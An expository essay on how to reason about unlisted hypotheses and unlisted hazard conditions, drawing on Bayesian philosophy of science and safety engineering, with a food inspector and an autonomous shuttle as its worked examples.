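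Shaving off is even less suitable for a safety list. Suppose the shuttle's engineers reserve some probability for unlisted conditions and transfer part of it to each new condition they discover. The reserve will be smaller after they have found smoke, the runner and the reflections on wet asphalt. But three discoveries in quick succession might reasonably convince them that there are more conditions to find than they had supposed, in which case the reserve should grow. Shaving off keeps the total probability at one, but it doesn't account for what the engineers learn from having missed something.

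### The likelihood of evidence under the catch-all

To use the catch-all in Bayes' rule, the inspector needs its prior and also its likelihood, which is the probability of five positives if the kitchen were neither careful nor careless in the way she had assumed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that nobody can state the likelihood for a scientific catch-all, because it covers every hypothesis that scientists are not taking seriously, including those they have not yet thought of.

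The difficulty is partly mathematical. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the unstated hypotheses, the likelihood of the catch-all is a weighted average,

P(E | catch-all) = w₁P(E | K₁) + w₂P(E | K₂) + …,

where each weight *w* is the share of the catch-all's probability that belongs to one of them. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, while strips that had passed their expiry date and stopped working would make them impossible. The average could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the weights. To set the weights, the inspector would have to state the hypotheses, and then they would no longer be in the catch-all.

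Romanovskiy compares the catch-all to a container of names. We do not know how large the container is or how many names it holds, we cannot read the names, and we would not know what they stood for if we could. Our ignorance here is worse than an ordinary person's ignorance of particle physics, because other people understand particle physics.

The philosopher Michael Strevens raised, and quickly dismissed, the idea of giving the catch-all the average likelihood of the stated hypotheses. For the inspector that average is 0.00016, whereas the hypothesis she had overlooked has a likelihood of 1. Romanovskiy makes the same point with special relativity, under which a constant speed of light in a vacuum has a probability of 1, higher than any average over the earlier theories. An unstated hypothesis becomes interesting when the stated ones explain the evidence badly, which is exactly when their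 average is a poor guide to its likelihood.

Some catch-alls have a usable likelihood. Romanovskiy takes an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in which the only stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The catch-all is then that she is not pregnant, and its likelihood is the test's false-positive rate. The manufacturer can measure this rate by testing women who are not pregnant, without listing the other reasons a test might turn positive. Similarly, an engineer with enough records of trips on which an unlisted condition arose could in principle estimate the danger of such conditions by counting how many of those trips ended in injury, without having named the conditions beforehand.

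### Why a ranking is not enough for safety

Salmon avoided the problem by comparing only the theories that scientists have stated. If T₁ and T₂ are two of them, dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)].

P(E) cancels, which removes the catch-all from the comparison. This comparison may be all that scientists need to decide which of two theories to work on, and Salmon holds that this is the choice they actually face.

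The inspector can use the same formula. With equal priors, a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one after five positives. But under both hypotheses the strips never err, so this ratio would be a bad reason to close the restaurant. She needs the probability that the kitchen is careless, which she can't get from the ratio alone.

A safety case likewise depends on an absolute probability. In the shuttle's formula,

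P(harm) = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*,

the engineers have proved *a*, the probability of harm on a trip that meets only listed conditions. For a single trip, *c* corresponds to the prior of the catch-all and *b* to its likelihood, with harm as the evidence. The regulator wants the total, so *c* and *b* do not cancel.

Unlisted conditions can even reverse a comparison between two designs. Where they account for most of the risk, a proved risk figure ten times lower for the listed conditions barely lowers the total. The design with the lower proved figure can then be the more dangerous one if it copes slightly worse with unlisted conditions, perhaps because its engineers tuned it closely to the listed ones. Salmon's method would still be sound for choosing between two stated theories, because the prior and likelihood of the catch-all do not affect the ratio of the two theories' probabilities.

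### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed Shimony's suggestion into a formal system they call open-minded Bayesianism. It has a "vocal" and a "silent" version, which differ in how they represent a person's ignorance.

In the vocal version, she gives the catch-all a symbol in place of a number. Its prior is τ (the Greek letter tau), which is somewhere between 0 and 1, and its likelihood is *x*. She multiplies the priors of her stated hypotheses by (1 − τ), so that everything still adds up to one. The overall probability of the evidence becomes

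P(E) = (1 − τ)P(E | stated) + τ*x*,

where P(E | stated) is the probability of the evidence if one of the stated hypotheses is true. This has the same form as the shuttle's formula. Nobody can work out P(E) or any posterior as a number, because the unknown symbols appear in all of them, but they cancel from the ratio of two stated hypotheses.

In the silent version, she never mentions the catch-all. She states every probability assuming that one of her listed hypotheses is true. If she adds a new hypothesis and gives it a posterior of *p*, she multiplies all the old posteriors by (1 − *p*). In both versions, adding a hypothesis leaves the ratios among the old ones unchanged.

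Wenmackers and Romeijn find the vocal version cumbersome, and they think the silent one leaves people too free to choose the posterior of a new hypothesis. They therefore recommend a hybrid. The inspector stays silent while she collects evidence. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she briefly becomes vocal, decides what prior it should have had before the tests, and applies Bayes' rule to the evidence she already has.

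This example uses made-up numbers for the catch-all, which Wenmackers and Romeijn would leave as a symbol. Suppose the inspector's priors were 0.45 for a careful kitchen, 0.45 for a careless one and 0.10 for the catch-all. After the five positives, she thinks of contaminated strips and gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.01, which leaves 0.09 in the catch-all. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for contamination and 0.45 × 0.00032 = 0.000144 for carelessness. The odds are about 69 to 1 in favour of contamination over carelessness. If she had given the stated hypotheses equal priors, as Wenmackers and Romeijn do, the odds would have been 3,125 to 1.

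This shows how evidence that a person already has can support a hypothesis she has only just thought of. But the odds still do not tell the inspector how probable contamination is. That depends on *x*, the probability of five positives if something she has still not thought of is true:

| Value of *x* | Contaminated strips | Careless kitchen | Something still unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
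| 0.01 | 90.5% | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 0.8% | 47.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% |

The odds of contamination against carelessness are 69 to 1 in every row, yet the probability of contamination falls from nearly 99% to 10%.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their system gives only conditional beliefs. An inspector can use it to work out what to believe if she supposes, without committing herself, that one of her stated hypotheses is true. For an engineer, the guarantee is therefore model-relative, because every figure is conditional on the list being complete.

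They also answer Earman by arguing that successive theories cannot use up the catch-all's probability, since it has no definite prior. De Heide replies that it is unclear what an "indefinite" prior is. If τ has a value that the inspector does not know, she can take only a limited amount of probability from it, but if it has no value, she can take as much as she likes.

De Heide also shows that an open-minded Bayesian can keep making wrong predictions forever. An ordinary Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one will, with probability one, end up making the right predictions, but an open-minded Bayesian has no such guarantee if people keep proposing new hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair and she has already considered that hypothesis. Every so often, somebody proposes a new, false hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be heads, and she gives it a posterior of 0.6. Each time, she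 will put the probability of heads at 0.6 or more, however long she has watched the coin.

The danger is greatest when people invent hypotheses to fit results they have already seen. Such a hypothesis can have a likelihood of 1, so it needs only a tiny prior to become more probable than its rivals. In the inspector's case, a prior of about one in 7,000 would have been enough to make contamination as probable as carelessness. De Heide's remedy gives new hypotheses no credit for old evidence, by setting their likelihood on that evidence equal to the probability the reasoner had given it. This protects the reasoner's long-run predictions, but it would also stop the inspector from using her five positives to support contamination. An accident investigator faces a similar choice, because most explanations of an accident come from people who already know how it ended.

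None of this helps anyone think of the missing hypothesis. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (2021) argues more broadly that Bayesian accounts of science are inadequate if the goal is to solve problems and not merely to reconstruct them. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to introduce a hypothesis outside their system, but they describe a warning sign. Typically, every stated hypothesis gives the evidence a very low likelihood, when other evidence with a much higher likelihood had seemed possible. The comparison matters because any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a likelihood of about one in a million, which alone is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. For a shuttle, the surprising evidence might be the accident that the list of safety conditions was supposed to prevent.

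### Reverse Bayesianism and its counterexamples

The rule that old ratios stay the same also applies more widely in the study of awareness growth. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a form of it that philosophers call *reverse Bayesianism*. When someone learns that a hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule removes it and keeps the ratios among hypotheses that predicted the evidence equally well. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. De Canson counts Wenmackers and Romeijn and the philosopher Richard Bradley among the defenders of this rule, and Jennifer Carr, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson among its critics. Romanovskiy builds two further counterexamples on one of Steele and Stefánsson's and concludes that the rule has exceptions.

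The food inspector's case can supply one. Before she thought of contamination, she considered a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. If she keeps this ratio, she will still think the kitchen almost certainly careless even if the strips turn out to be useless. But suppose contaminated strips are equally likely to end up in either kind of kitchen. Using the numbers above and ignoring whatever remains in the catch-all, she should now put the probability of a careless kitchen at about 51% and a careful one at about 49%. The ratio changes because results from contaminated strips are not evidence about which kind of kitchen it is.

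A defender of the rule could say that the inspector should apply it instead to her priors, which were equal before the tests and could remain equal after she thought of contamination. She would then apply Bayes' rule to the five positives again and get the right answer. Romanovskiy attributes a similar procedure to Strevens, who suggests that people rebuild their list of possibilities, set new priors and then take account of all the evidence they have ever had. To do this, they need the original evidence, not just their conclusions. The inspector could start again if she had written down "five positive strips", but not if she had written only "five infected dishes".

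Going back to the priors does not always help. Suppose the shuttle's engineers think it is equally likely to hit a cyclist or a pedestrian on a given evening. One of them then thinks of the possibility of smoke, which would hide a pedestrian from the camera but not a cyclist's lamp. They have observed nothing new, but they should now think the shuttle is more likely to hit a pedestrian. A defender might say that the rule covers only probabilities that the new possibility does not affect, but the rule does not help the engineers work out which ones those are.

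When engineers add a condition to a safety list, they may therefore have to revise their beliefs about the conditions already on it, as well as reduce the reserve. Romanovskiy still gives reverse Bayesianism a place in a general procedure for revising beliefs, and it seems sensible to keep an old ratio until there is a reason to change it.

### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

De Canson argues that philosophers have been too quick to call catch-alls defective. She imagines someone who has never heard of short stories, receives a wrapped book, and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. If they later learn that the short story genre exists, their awareness has grown, and the question is how to represent their state of mind beforehand.

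Steele and Stefánsson treat the possibilities a person knows about as the whole space, and expand the space when she discovers another. They avoid the catch-all because they think she has no idea how to specify its content. De Canson keeps the space fixed and includes "something else" from the start. If the person learns of short stories, for example, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poems" might split into verse and prose poems. On de Canson's account, awareness grows when a person becomes better able to tell possibilities apart. Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of treatment "far more elegant" than their own.

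Their objection was that someone who does not know what a proposition says cannot judge how probable it is. De Canson answers with cases in which someone can. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows that successful theories have often failed may be confident that the right one has not yet appeared, a conclusion that Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives also supports. Knowing what a proposition says is also not enough to judge its probability, since the recipient may know exactly what novels and poems are and still have no idea which is more likely.

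Romanovskiy, writing about an earlier version of her argument and those of others, is less optimistic. He grants that the history of physics may justify a high probability for the catch-all when the question is what matter is made of. But this history gives little guidance on whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas, and none to a woman wondering whether her partner will take her to a restaurant she has not thought of. She may have no idea, and may refuse to bet on it at any odds.

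He also considers the philosopher Patrick Maher's proposal to refer to unknown theories by the order in which they will appear. Someone might bet on whether the next theory in a field will be true without knowing its content. Romanovskiy doubts that anybody has an opinion about the seventh theory from now. For a safety list, though, asking about the next entry could be useful, because engineers who have added ten conditions since testing began may have a reasonable view of how serious the eleventh will be.

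De Canson argues persuasively that we can have evidence about the catch-all. The shuttle's engineers, for example, have some if they know what other teams have missed. But her examples support judgements such as "likely" and "very likely", whereas a safety case may need to show that a probability is below one in a million.

Romanovskiy's observation that people can decline to bet also has less force in engineering. The woman waiting for her dinner loses nothing by having no opinion, but an engineer who puts the shuttle into service has in effect bet on the catch-all, whether or not she has assigned it a probability. She could decline the bet only by keeping the shuttle in the garage.

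### Whether an unnamed failure has a probability

Someone might go further than Salmon and say that a failure nobody has named is not an event, so it cannot have a probability. Mathematicians define probabilities on an *algebra* of events, which also includes, for each event in it, the event that it does not happen. Before anyone has thought of smoke, nobody can put "the shuttle meets smoke" into the algebra. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, since in their system nobody can pick out a part of the catch-all and give it a probability.

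The objection does not apply to the catch-all as a whole. If "this trip meets only listed conditions" belongs to the algebra, so does its negation, which is the catch-all. De Canson uses the same property to argue that someone who thinks the book may be a novel or poems must already have a credence that it is neither. The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick similarly added an "other" category to a list of accident scenarios.

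The engineers still have to decide what counts as everything that might happen. If they use Shakeri's scheme and have analysed every combination of the listed attributes, the catch-all is empty and its probability is zero. This doesn't prove that the list is complete, because none of those combinations includes smoke. Wenmackers and Romeijn recognise the problem in their own field. They say that changes to the set of possible observations are generally more radical than new hypotheses, and that they have not dealt with such changes.

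It is better to define the catch-all over trips. Somebody either gets hurt on a trip through smoke or does not. Even if the engineers could not have described the smoke in advance, an investigator can examine the trip afterwards and judge whether it met a relevant condition missing from the list. On this definition, *c* is the probability of a clear enough event. Its value is still unknown, but this is due to a lack of evidence, not a fault in the mathematics.

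### Putting numbers on unstated explanations

Physicists have tried to estimate probabilities that depend on explanations nobody has stated. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* concerns supersymmetry, the conjecture that every known type of particle has a partner with a different spin. Some of the evidence for it also bears on grand unification, the hypothesis that three of the fundamental forces are aspects of a single force. The calculated strengths of these three forces nearly coincide at extremely high energies. To weigh this as evidence, physicists need to know how probable such a near-match would be if grand unification were false.

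"Grand unification is false" does not predict how strong the forces are, because it is not a theory. The paper therefore treats the strengths as random. It gives each of the three forces a number that depends on its strength, draws these numbers evenly from the range 0 to 10, and counts them as meeting if no two differ by more than 0.42. The probability that they meet is 3*d*² − 2*d*³, where *d* is 0.42 divided by the width of the range. This is about 0.5% for the range 0 to 10 and 4.7% for the range 0 to 3.2.

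The paper favours the wider range but says that no way of sampling the numbers is "technically defensible". If grand unification made the meeting certain, this evidence would multiply the odds in its favour by about 200 with the wider range but only by about 21 with the narrower one.

Random numbers also represent only a coincidence. An explanation that nobody has thought of might make the meeting as probable as grand unification does, and the model includes separate priors for such explanations. Under the model's two guidelines, priors should reflect how successful predictions in the field have been and should not differ greatly without a reason. The results still depend on a physicist's general outlook. When the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, failed to find the partners, the optimists in the model became moderately less confident, while the pessimist's credence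 hardly changed.

The model shows that people can reason openly and consistently about unstated explanations. They can write down their assumptions, and others can see the effect of changing them. An engineer who chose a value for *b* by imagining random disturbances to the shuttle's sensors could do the same. But if two defensible ranges for those disturbances gave her values of *b* that differed tenfold, and unlisted conditions accounted for most of the risk, her estimate of the total risk would also differ almost tenfold.

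### How large the reserve must be

An engineer who follows Cromwell's rule must give *c* a positive value, because it is logically possible for a trip to meet an unlisted condition. The same applies to *b*, because it is logically possible for such a trip to end in injury. Her reserve is the product of *c* and *b*, so it cannot be zero. A safety case that reports the proved figure as the whole probability of harm breaks this rule, even if it never mentions unlisted conditions.

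But the rule allows any reserve above zero. One engineer could coherently set aside one in a trillion per trip, and another could set aside one in a million. The first engineer's total would be barely above the shuttle's proved figure, and the second's would be about a thousand times as high. It would take a long time to learn from experience which total was closer, since even at the higher figure the shuttle fleet would average one injury every sixteen months.

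The engineers may not need to choose a single value. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent an open-minded person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one, and de Canson thinks this approach to catch-alls deserves more attention. Such a set can give a range of probabilities, and a safety case depends on the upper end. If the engineers could show that at most one trip in 10,000 meets an unlisted condition, but knew nothing about how dangerous those trips are, the probability of harm would lie between about one in a billion and about one in 10,000. To lower the upper end, they would need evidence that unlisted conditions are rarer than this or that the shuttle usually handles them safely.

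## Arguments that a list is complete

If engineers could justify the claim that their list is complete, they would not need a reserve for unlisted conditions. They might try to justify it by logic, by fixing the vocabulary they use to describe hazards, by deriving their world model from physics, or by searching hard for omissions and finding none.

### Dividing up one attribute

Visibility on every trip is either under 50 metres or at least 50 metres. This is true by logic, so no discovery about the street can overturn it. If the shuttle's engineers divide every attribute this way, each trip falls into exactly one combination of values. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily check.

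A division like this can cover conditions that nobody has thought of. If the shuttle stops whenever visibility falls below 50 metres, it will stop in thick smoke even though none of its engineers considered smoke. The rule works because it is based on reduced visibility, an effect that smoke, fog, dust, spray and many other causes can produce. A list of causes, such as rain and fog, would have left smoke out.

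An exhaustive division of one attribute gives no information about any other. If engineers measure how far a camera can see through smoke, for example, they don't learn how fast pedestrians are moving, and the pedestrians may be running from the fire that produced the smoke.

### Completeness relative to a vocabulary

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin has worked for years on a more ambitious answer. His *Ontological Analysis* (2005) puts the problem as two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He held that the common methods of hazard analysis cannot answer them.

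Ladkin (2016) rejects the slogan that completeness is impossible. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he points out that hazard-analysis teams spend much of their time discussing whether their analysis is complete. He says any decent method comes with at least an informal test of *relative completeness*, meaning completeness by some stated criterion. He advises analysts to state an objective criterion, show that they have identified every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what the criterion fails to cover.

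Ladkin prefers to judge a list's completeness against a vocabulary. In his method, Ontological Hazard Analysis, analysts list the kinds of object in the system, their properties and the relations between them, and then try to find every hazard that they can express in those terms. The method borrows an idea from his earlier work on a mobile-phone protocol. His group first described the protocol as a simple queue, in which messages come out in the order they went in. They added a little detail at a time until they reached the real algorithm, and proved at each step that the new description still satisfied the previous one. Anyone who doubted whether they had thought of everything then had to question only the first description, the queue.

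The analysis has five steps:

1. The analysts write a very abstract description of the system, called Level 0, with a small vocabulary.
2. They identify the hazards that this vocabulary can express. If it is small enough, they go through every possible statement. Otherwise they use prompts, such as "no", "more" or "late", and apply each one to every term.
3. Some of the hazards they think of will need words that the vocabulary lacks. They define these words in existing terms if they can and carry the rest forward.
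4. They write a more detailed description, Level 1, and define every Level 0 term in Level 1 terms. They translate the old safety requirements and add any new ones needed to guarantee them.
5. They repeat this until the description is detailed enough to build from, or for conventional risk analysis to take over.

Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, report two applications. One concerned lightly used German railway lines without signals, where a dispatcher tells drivers when they may proceed. Level 0 had two kinds of object, trains and blocks of track, and three relations: a train is in a block, may occupy it under the dispatcher's control, or may occupy it under local control. The analysts started with 256 statements about two trains and one block and reduced them to a couple of dozen that were not equivalent to one another. Six of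 these concerned safety, for example that if a train is in a block, no other train may occupy it under the dispatcher's control.

At Level 1 the analysts divided blocks into station tracks and the stretches between stations, which gave them 12 safety requirements. Level 2 introduced clearances and two more requirements, one of which forbids clearing a train for a block already cleared for another. Level 3 added the messages between driver and dispatcher. A programmer then wrote code for these exchanges and proved that it matched the Level 3 description. According to Stuphorn and colleagues, the remaining risk lay in the hardware, the communications equipment, the compiler and the people using the system.

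This is a real proof of completeness, but few systems are simple enough for it. Three yes-or-no facts allow 256 non-equivalent statements, four allow 65,536, and five allow more than four billion. The textbook chapter *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* accepts that analysts can probably enumerate everything only when Level 0 is "very, very simple".

The other application concerned the network that carries messages between a car's sensors, controllers and brakes. The analysts combined each of the 14 terms in their original vocabulary with 13 prompts to get 182 possible deviations, and judged 59 of them meaningful. The original vocabulary could express only about 32% of the deviations. This rose to 84% after one round of refinement and 95% after a second, by which point the vocabulary had grown to 54 terms.

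When analysts can't express something in their vocabulary, the failure is useful because it reveals a gap. For example, in *OHA-Beispiel*, Ladkin (2010) began with messages that had a deadline. Applying the prompt "early" to "deadline" suggested that a message could also arrive too soon, so he needed a term for the whole interval in which it should arrive. He also reports that hazards missed at one level tend to turn up at a later one, although he says he has "no theoretical grounds" for expecting this.

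The method does not reliably find hazards far from its starting vocabulary. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* uses the example of a pressure tank in a chemical plant. The analyst lists 18 objects from a diagram, including the tank, its pipes and its valves. The diagram shows no rivets, so the first vocabulary cannot describe a badly riveted joint giving way at a pressure the tank should withstand. A later refinement might add rivets, but only if somebody decides to describe how the tank is held together. Similarly, in the railway example, nobody can describe a tree across the line using the words "train" and "block". Level 2 includes a relation for whether the dispatcher knows of any obstruction, but an unreported tree would not change that relation.

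Other engineers on the mailing list had reservations. Bennett (2016) argued that engineers are only required to use their best efforts, and that a system can probably still produce a new hazard after they think they have listed them all. Ladkin (2016) quotes another participant, Drew Rae, who held that analysts can settle the internal question only if they have a complete causal model of the system and can keep it accurate. The railway analysts did not need such a model at Level 0, because they were working out the consequences of a rule. It is harder to do without one when the hazards are physical causes, such as electrical interference or failing rivets.

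The shuttle's engineers would face the same difficulty. At Level 0 they might require that the shuttle never drives into a person, which covers every such collision, whatever its cause. At the next level they would require the shuttle to detect anyone in its path in time to stop, and they would then have to list what could prevent detection. The railway's designers could choose their system's messages and then prove that those messages enforced the rule, but the shuttle's engineers have to discover what can obscure a camera on a public street.

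Relative completeness is still useful. Ladkin argues that analysts can demonstrate it objectively to third parties such as safety assessors, which they can't do with an unstructured list. He gives the example of a published hazard analysis that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson showed to be incomplete by formal analysis. Jan Sanders then used Ontological Hazard Analysis to find features that Jackson had also missed. The example supports the method, but it also shows how easily a careful analysis can leave something out.

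Taylor similarly writes in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that an analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which he has not yet investigated. A stated vocabulary makes this possible for the types of hazard that somebody can name.

Ladkin's position is compatible with that of Marko and colleagues. They claim that a complete list of everything that could happen on a road is impossible, whereas his claim concerns only the hazards that a particular vocabulary can express. They also allow that in comparatively simple environments, such as motorways, engineers can identify the relevant conditions with high confidence, although a small chance of something unforeseen always remains.

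### Deriving the world model from physics

An obvious way to avoid depending on the analysts' vocabulary is to start with the laws of physics, which apply to rivets and smoke whether or not anyone has listed them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if engineers succeeded in building it. The last column of this table applies their levels to the shuttle:

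| Level | World model | How smoke could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the system | The training data contain no smoke |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | The simulator never learned about smoke |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models of their own | Neither the generator nor the people testing it include smoke |
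| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts do not notice the omission |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | The starting conditions assumed in the proof exclude smoke |
| 5 | None, because the safety specification must hold in every possible world | It cannot be missing |

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed model allows. Suppose a simplified model records the shuttle's position only to the nearest metre. If the laws of motion allow the shuttle to be at metre 7 or metre 8 one second from now, the simplified model must allow both. It may also allow metre 9, which would make safety harder to prove but would not make a proof wrong. Anything engineers prove safe in a sound abstraction is therefore safe in the detailed model.

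Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are probably completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. Under their proposal, the specification would also require the system to stay within the domains where the theories are known to hold. They expect the computation to be immensely difficult.

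Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect laws of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. These facts are part of the *initial conditions*, the state of the world to which the laws apply. They say that people must infer these facts from observations and treat the remaining uncertainty cautiously.

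This caveat is decisive for the shuttle. The laws of physics allow smoke, but they also allow a pedestrian to be standing one metre in front of a moving shuttle. If the engineers permit every physically possible starting point, they cannot prove that the shuttle is safe, because it is unsafe from some of them. They have to exclude those starting points, and their description of what remains is another list that might be incomplete. A model derived from physics protects them from mistakes about how smoke scatters light, but they could still wrongly assume that there will be no smoke.

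A Level 5 claim must hold in every possible world, and "nobody is ever injured" does not, because in some possible world a falling wall pushes a pedestrian under the shuttle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not how they affect the world. The engineers might prove that the software never commands more than 32 km/h, whatever the sensors report. This proof is complete with respect to the street because it makes no assumptions about the street, but it does not by itself show that passengers and pedestrians are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining levels within one system, with stronger models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for its interactions with people.

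### Completeness as sufficiency

A list can be complete without naming every fact about the world, provided that the unnamed facts make no difference. This idea has a precise form. Let *X* stand for the values of all the listed attributes on a trip, *Z* for any further fact about the conditions, and *H* for harm. The list is complete for that harm if, for every *Z*,

P(*H* | *X*, *Z*) = P(*H* | *X*).

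The listed attributes are *sufficient* if, once someone knows their values, learning anything else about the conditions does not change the probability of harm. "Anything else" must exclude the harm itself, its effects, and events that the world model already treats as chance, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Because a completeness claim is about material changes, the probability may still change by an amount too small to matter.

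The colour of the station roof passes this test, but smoke does not. How much error smoke causes depends on how the engineers got their figure for P(*H* | *X*). If they measured it over many trips that included smoke at its usual frequency, the average already accounts for smoke and will become wrong only if that frequency changes. If they calculated it from a world model that left out smoke, the figure was wrong from the start.

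Data can show that a list is not sufficient without showing what is missing. Suppose the shuttle makes an emergency stop on 2% of trips in light rain at dusk, and it makes 100 such trips a week. If nothing else mattered and the trips were independent, the engineers would expect about two stops a week, and the probability of ten or more in a given week would be only about one in 30,000. If they see three such weeks in a year, something not on the list is almost certainly changing the risk.

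The absence of such a pattern proves much less, because a factor that never changed during the trips does not contribute to the variation between them. If no building site opened beside the route in the first year, no one could learn from that year's records that building sites matter.

Even a factor that does vary can be undetectable from the stops alone. For example, one trip in 100, chosen at random, might meet an unlisted condition that always causes an emergency stop, while the other 99 each have about a 1% chance of one. The overall rate would be 2%, and the stops would be scattered across the weeks exactly as if every trip had a 2% chance. Because each trip either has a stop or does not, no analysis of the stops alone can distinguish these two cases, however many trips there are. The engineers would have to record something else about the trips, which would require some idea of what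 to record.

Injuries are even harder to learn from because they are rare. Engineers can study emergency stops and other near misses instead, but a condition that causes injuries may not cause near misses. For example, a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian in smoke will not brake for them, so there will be no emergency stop to study.

### Attributes the specification omits

Sufficiency also clarifies the permissive rule, under which an attribute missing from a specification may take any value. Shakeri gives an example of a specification with three statements: the vehicle operates on motorways, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. It contains no statement about the weather, so under this rule the vehicle's domain includes a motorway in a blizzard.

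In his notation, a domain is a set *S* of combinations of attribute values. If somebody adds an attribute with the set of possible values *D*, the permissive reading turns the domain into *S* × *D*, which pairs every old combination with every value of the new attribute. Nobody has edited the specification, but it now covers conditions that its writers may never have considered. To claim that the system is safe throughout its domain is then, in effect, to claim that the omitted attributes make no material difference.

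The rule is reckless if a monitor uses it to decide whether to keep driving, as when the shuttle meets smoke, but it can be cautious for someone writing a proof. If the world model includes the weather and the specification does not restrict it, the proof has to cover blizzards. When the attempt fails, the engineers learn that they should have restricted the weather or improved the vehicle. They get no such warning about smoke if it is missing from the world model as well as the specification.

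A proof can hold in conditions that nobody considered, as long as its premises are true in them. For example, the engineers might prove that the shuttle can stop in time if its tyres have at least a certain grip and the camera detects people at 30 metres. Smoke matters because it makes the premise about the camera false. The result still holds on a blue road or during an eclipse, unless one of these reduces the grip below the minimum or prevents the camera from detecting people at that distance.

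The engineers can take each premise in turn and look for ways it could fail, or build the shuttle to check the premise as it drives. This is more manageable than asking whether they have listed every condition. A monitor that regularly tests whether the camera can detect a marker 30 metres ahead could respond to smoke without a smoke detector. The engineers would still have to show that detecting the marker is a good sign that the camera can detect a person, and that they have written down all their premises.

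### What a failed search is worth

Engineers often think a list is complete for the simpler reason that they looked for omissions and found none. Physicists sometimes reason the same way, trusting a theory they cannot yet test because nobody has found an alternative despite considerable effort. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines whether this failure is evidence for the theory.

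They use four variables. *T* is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations. *F* is the observation that scientists have looked for an alternative without finding one. *Y* is the unknown number of alternatives that fit the existing data and satisfy the constraints on a theory in the field. *D* is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends partly on the scientists' ability and resources.

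The argument makes five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would provide no further information about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A search is no more likely to fail when there are more alternatives, and no less likely to fail when the problem is harder.
4. The theory is no more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives.
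5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

From these, Dawid and colleagues prove that P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*), so failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Their proof comes down to an identity:

P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) = ½ Σ *d*ⱼ *y*ᵢ *y*ₖ (*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢⱼ − *f*ₖⱼ).

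Here *y*ᵢ is the prior probability that there are *i* alternatives, and *d*ⱼ is the prior probability of difficulty *j*. The probability that the theory is adequate given *i* alternatives is *t*ᵢ, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a search fails given *i* alternatives and difficulty *j*. The sum runs over all values of *i*, *j* and *k*. Neither bracket can be negative when *i* is smaller than *k*, and neither can be positive when *i* is larger. Their product is therefore never negative, and the fifth assumption ensures that it is positive in at least one term.

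A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain that there are.

The argument is simpler for a safety list. Let *Y* be the number of missing conditions, and let *T* be the claim that the list is complete. *T* is true exactly when *Y* is zero, which satisfies the first and fourth assumptions. If the list is complete, a search will find nothing, assuming nobody reports a false omission. If conditions are missing, a search sometimes finds one. A search that finds nothing must therefore raise the credence that the list is complete, unless that credence was already zero or one.

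How much it rises depends on how often a search of that kind would miss a real gap. Call this probability *m*. If the engineers start with a credence of *p* that the list is complete, Bayes' rule gives

P(complete | nothing found) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*].

Suppose the engineers' credence that the list is complete, *p*, is 0.2 before they search for gaps. If the search would miss a real gap 70% of the time, finding nothing raises the credence to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.26. If it would miss one only 10% of the time, the credence rises to 0.71. To reach 0.99, the engineers would need a search that misses a real gap at most about once in 400 times.

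They could also search repeatedly. Ten independent searches, each with a 70% chance of missing a gap, would all miss it less than 3% of the time, and finding nothing in any of them would raise the credence that the list is complete to about 0.90. But searches are rarely independent. If the same people use the same prompts and tend to overlook the same things, later searches may add almost nothing to the first.

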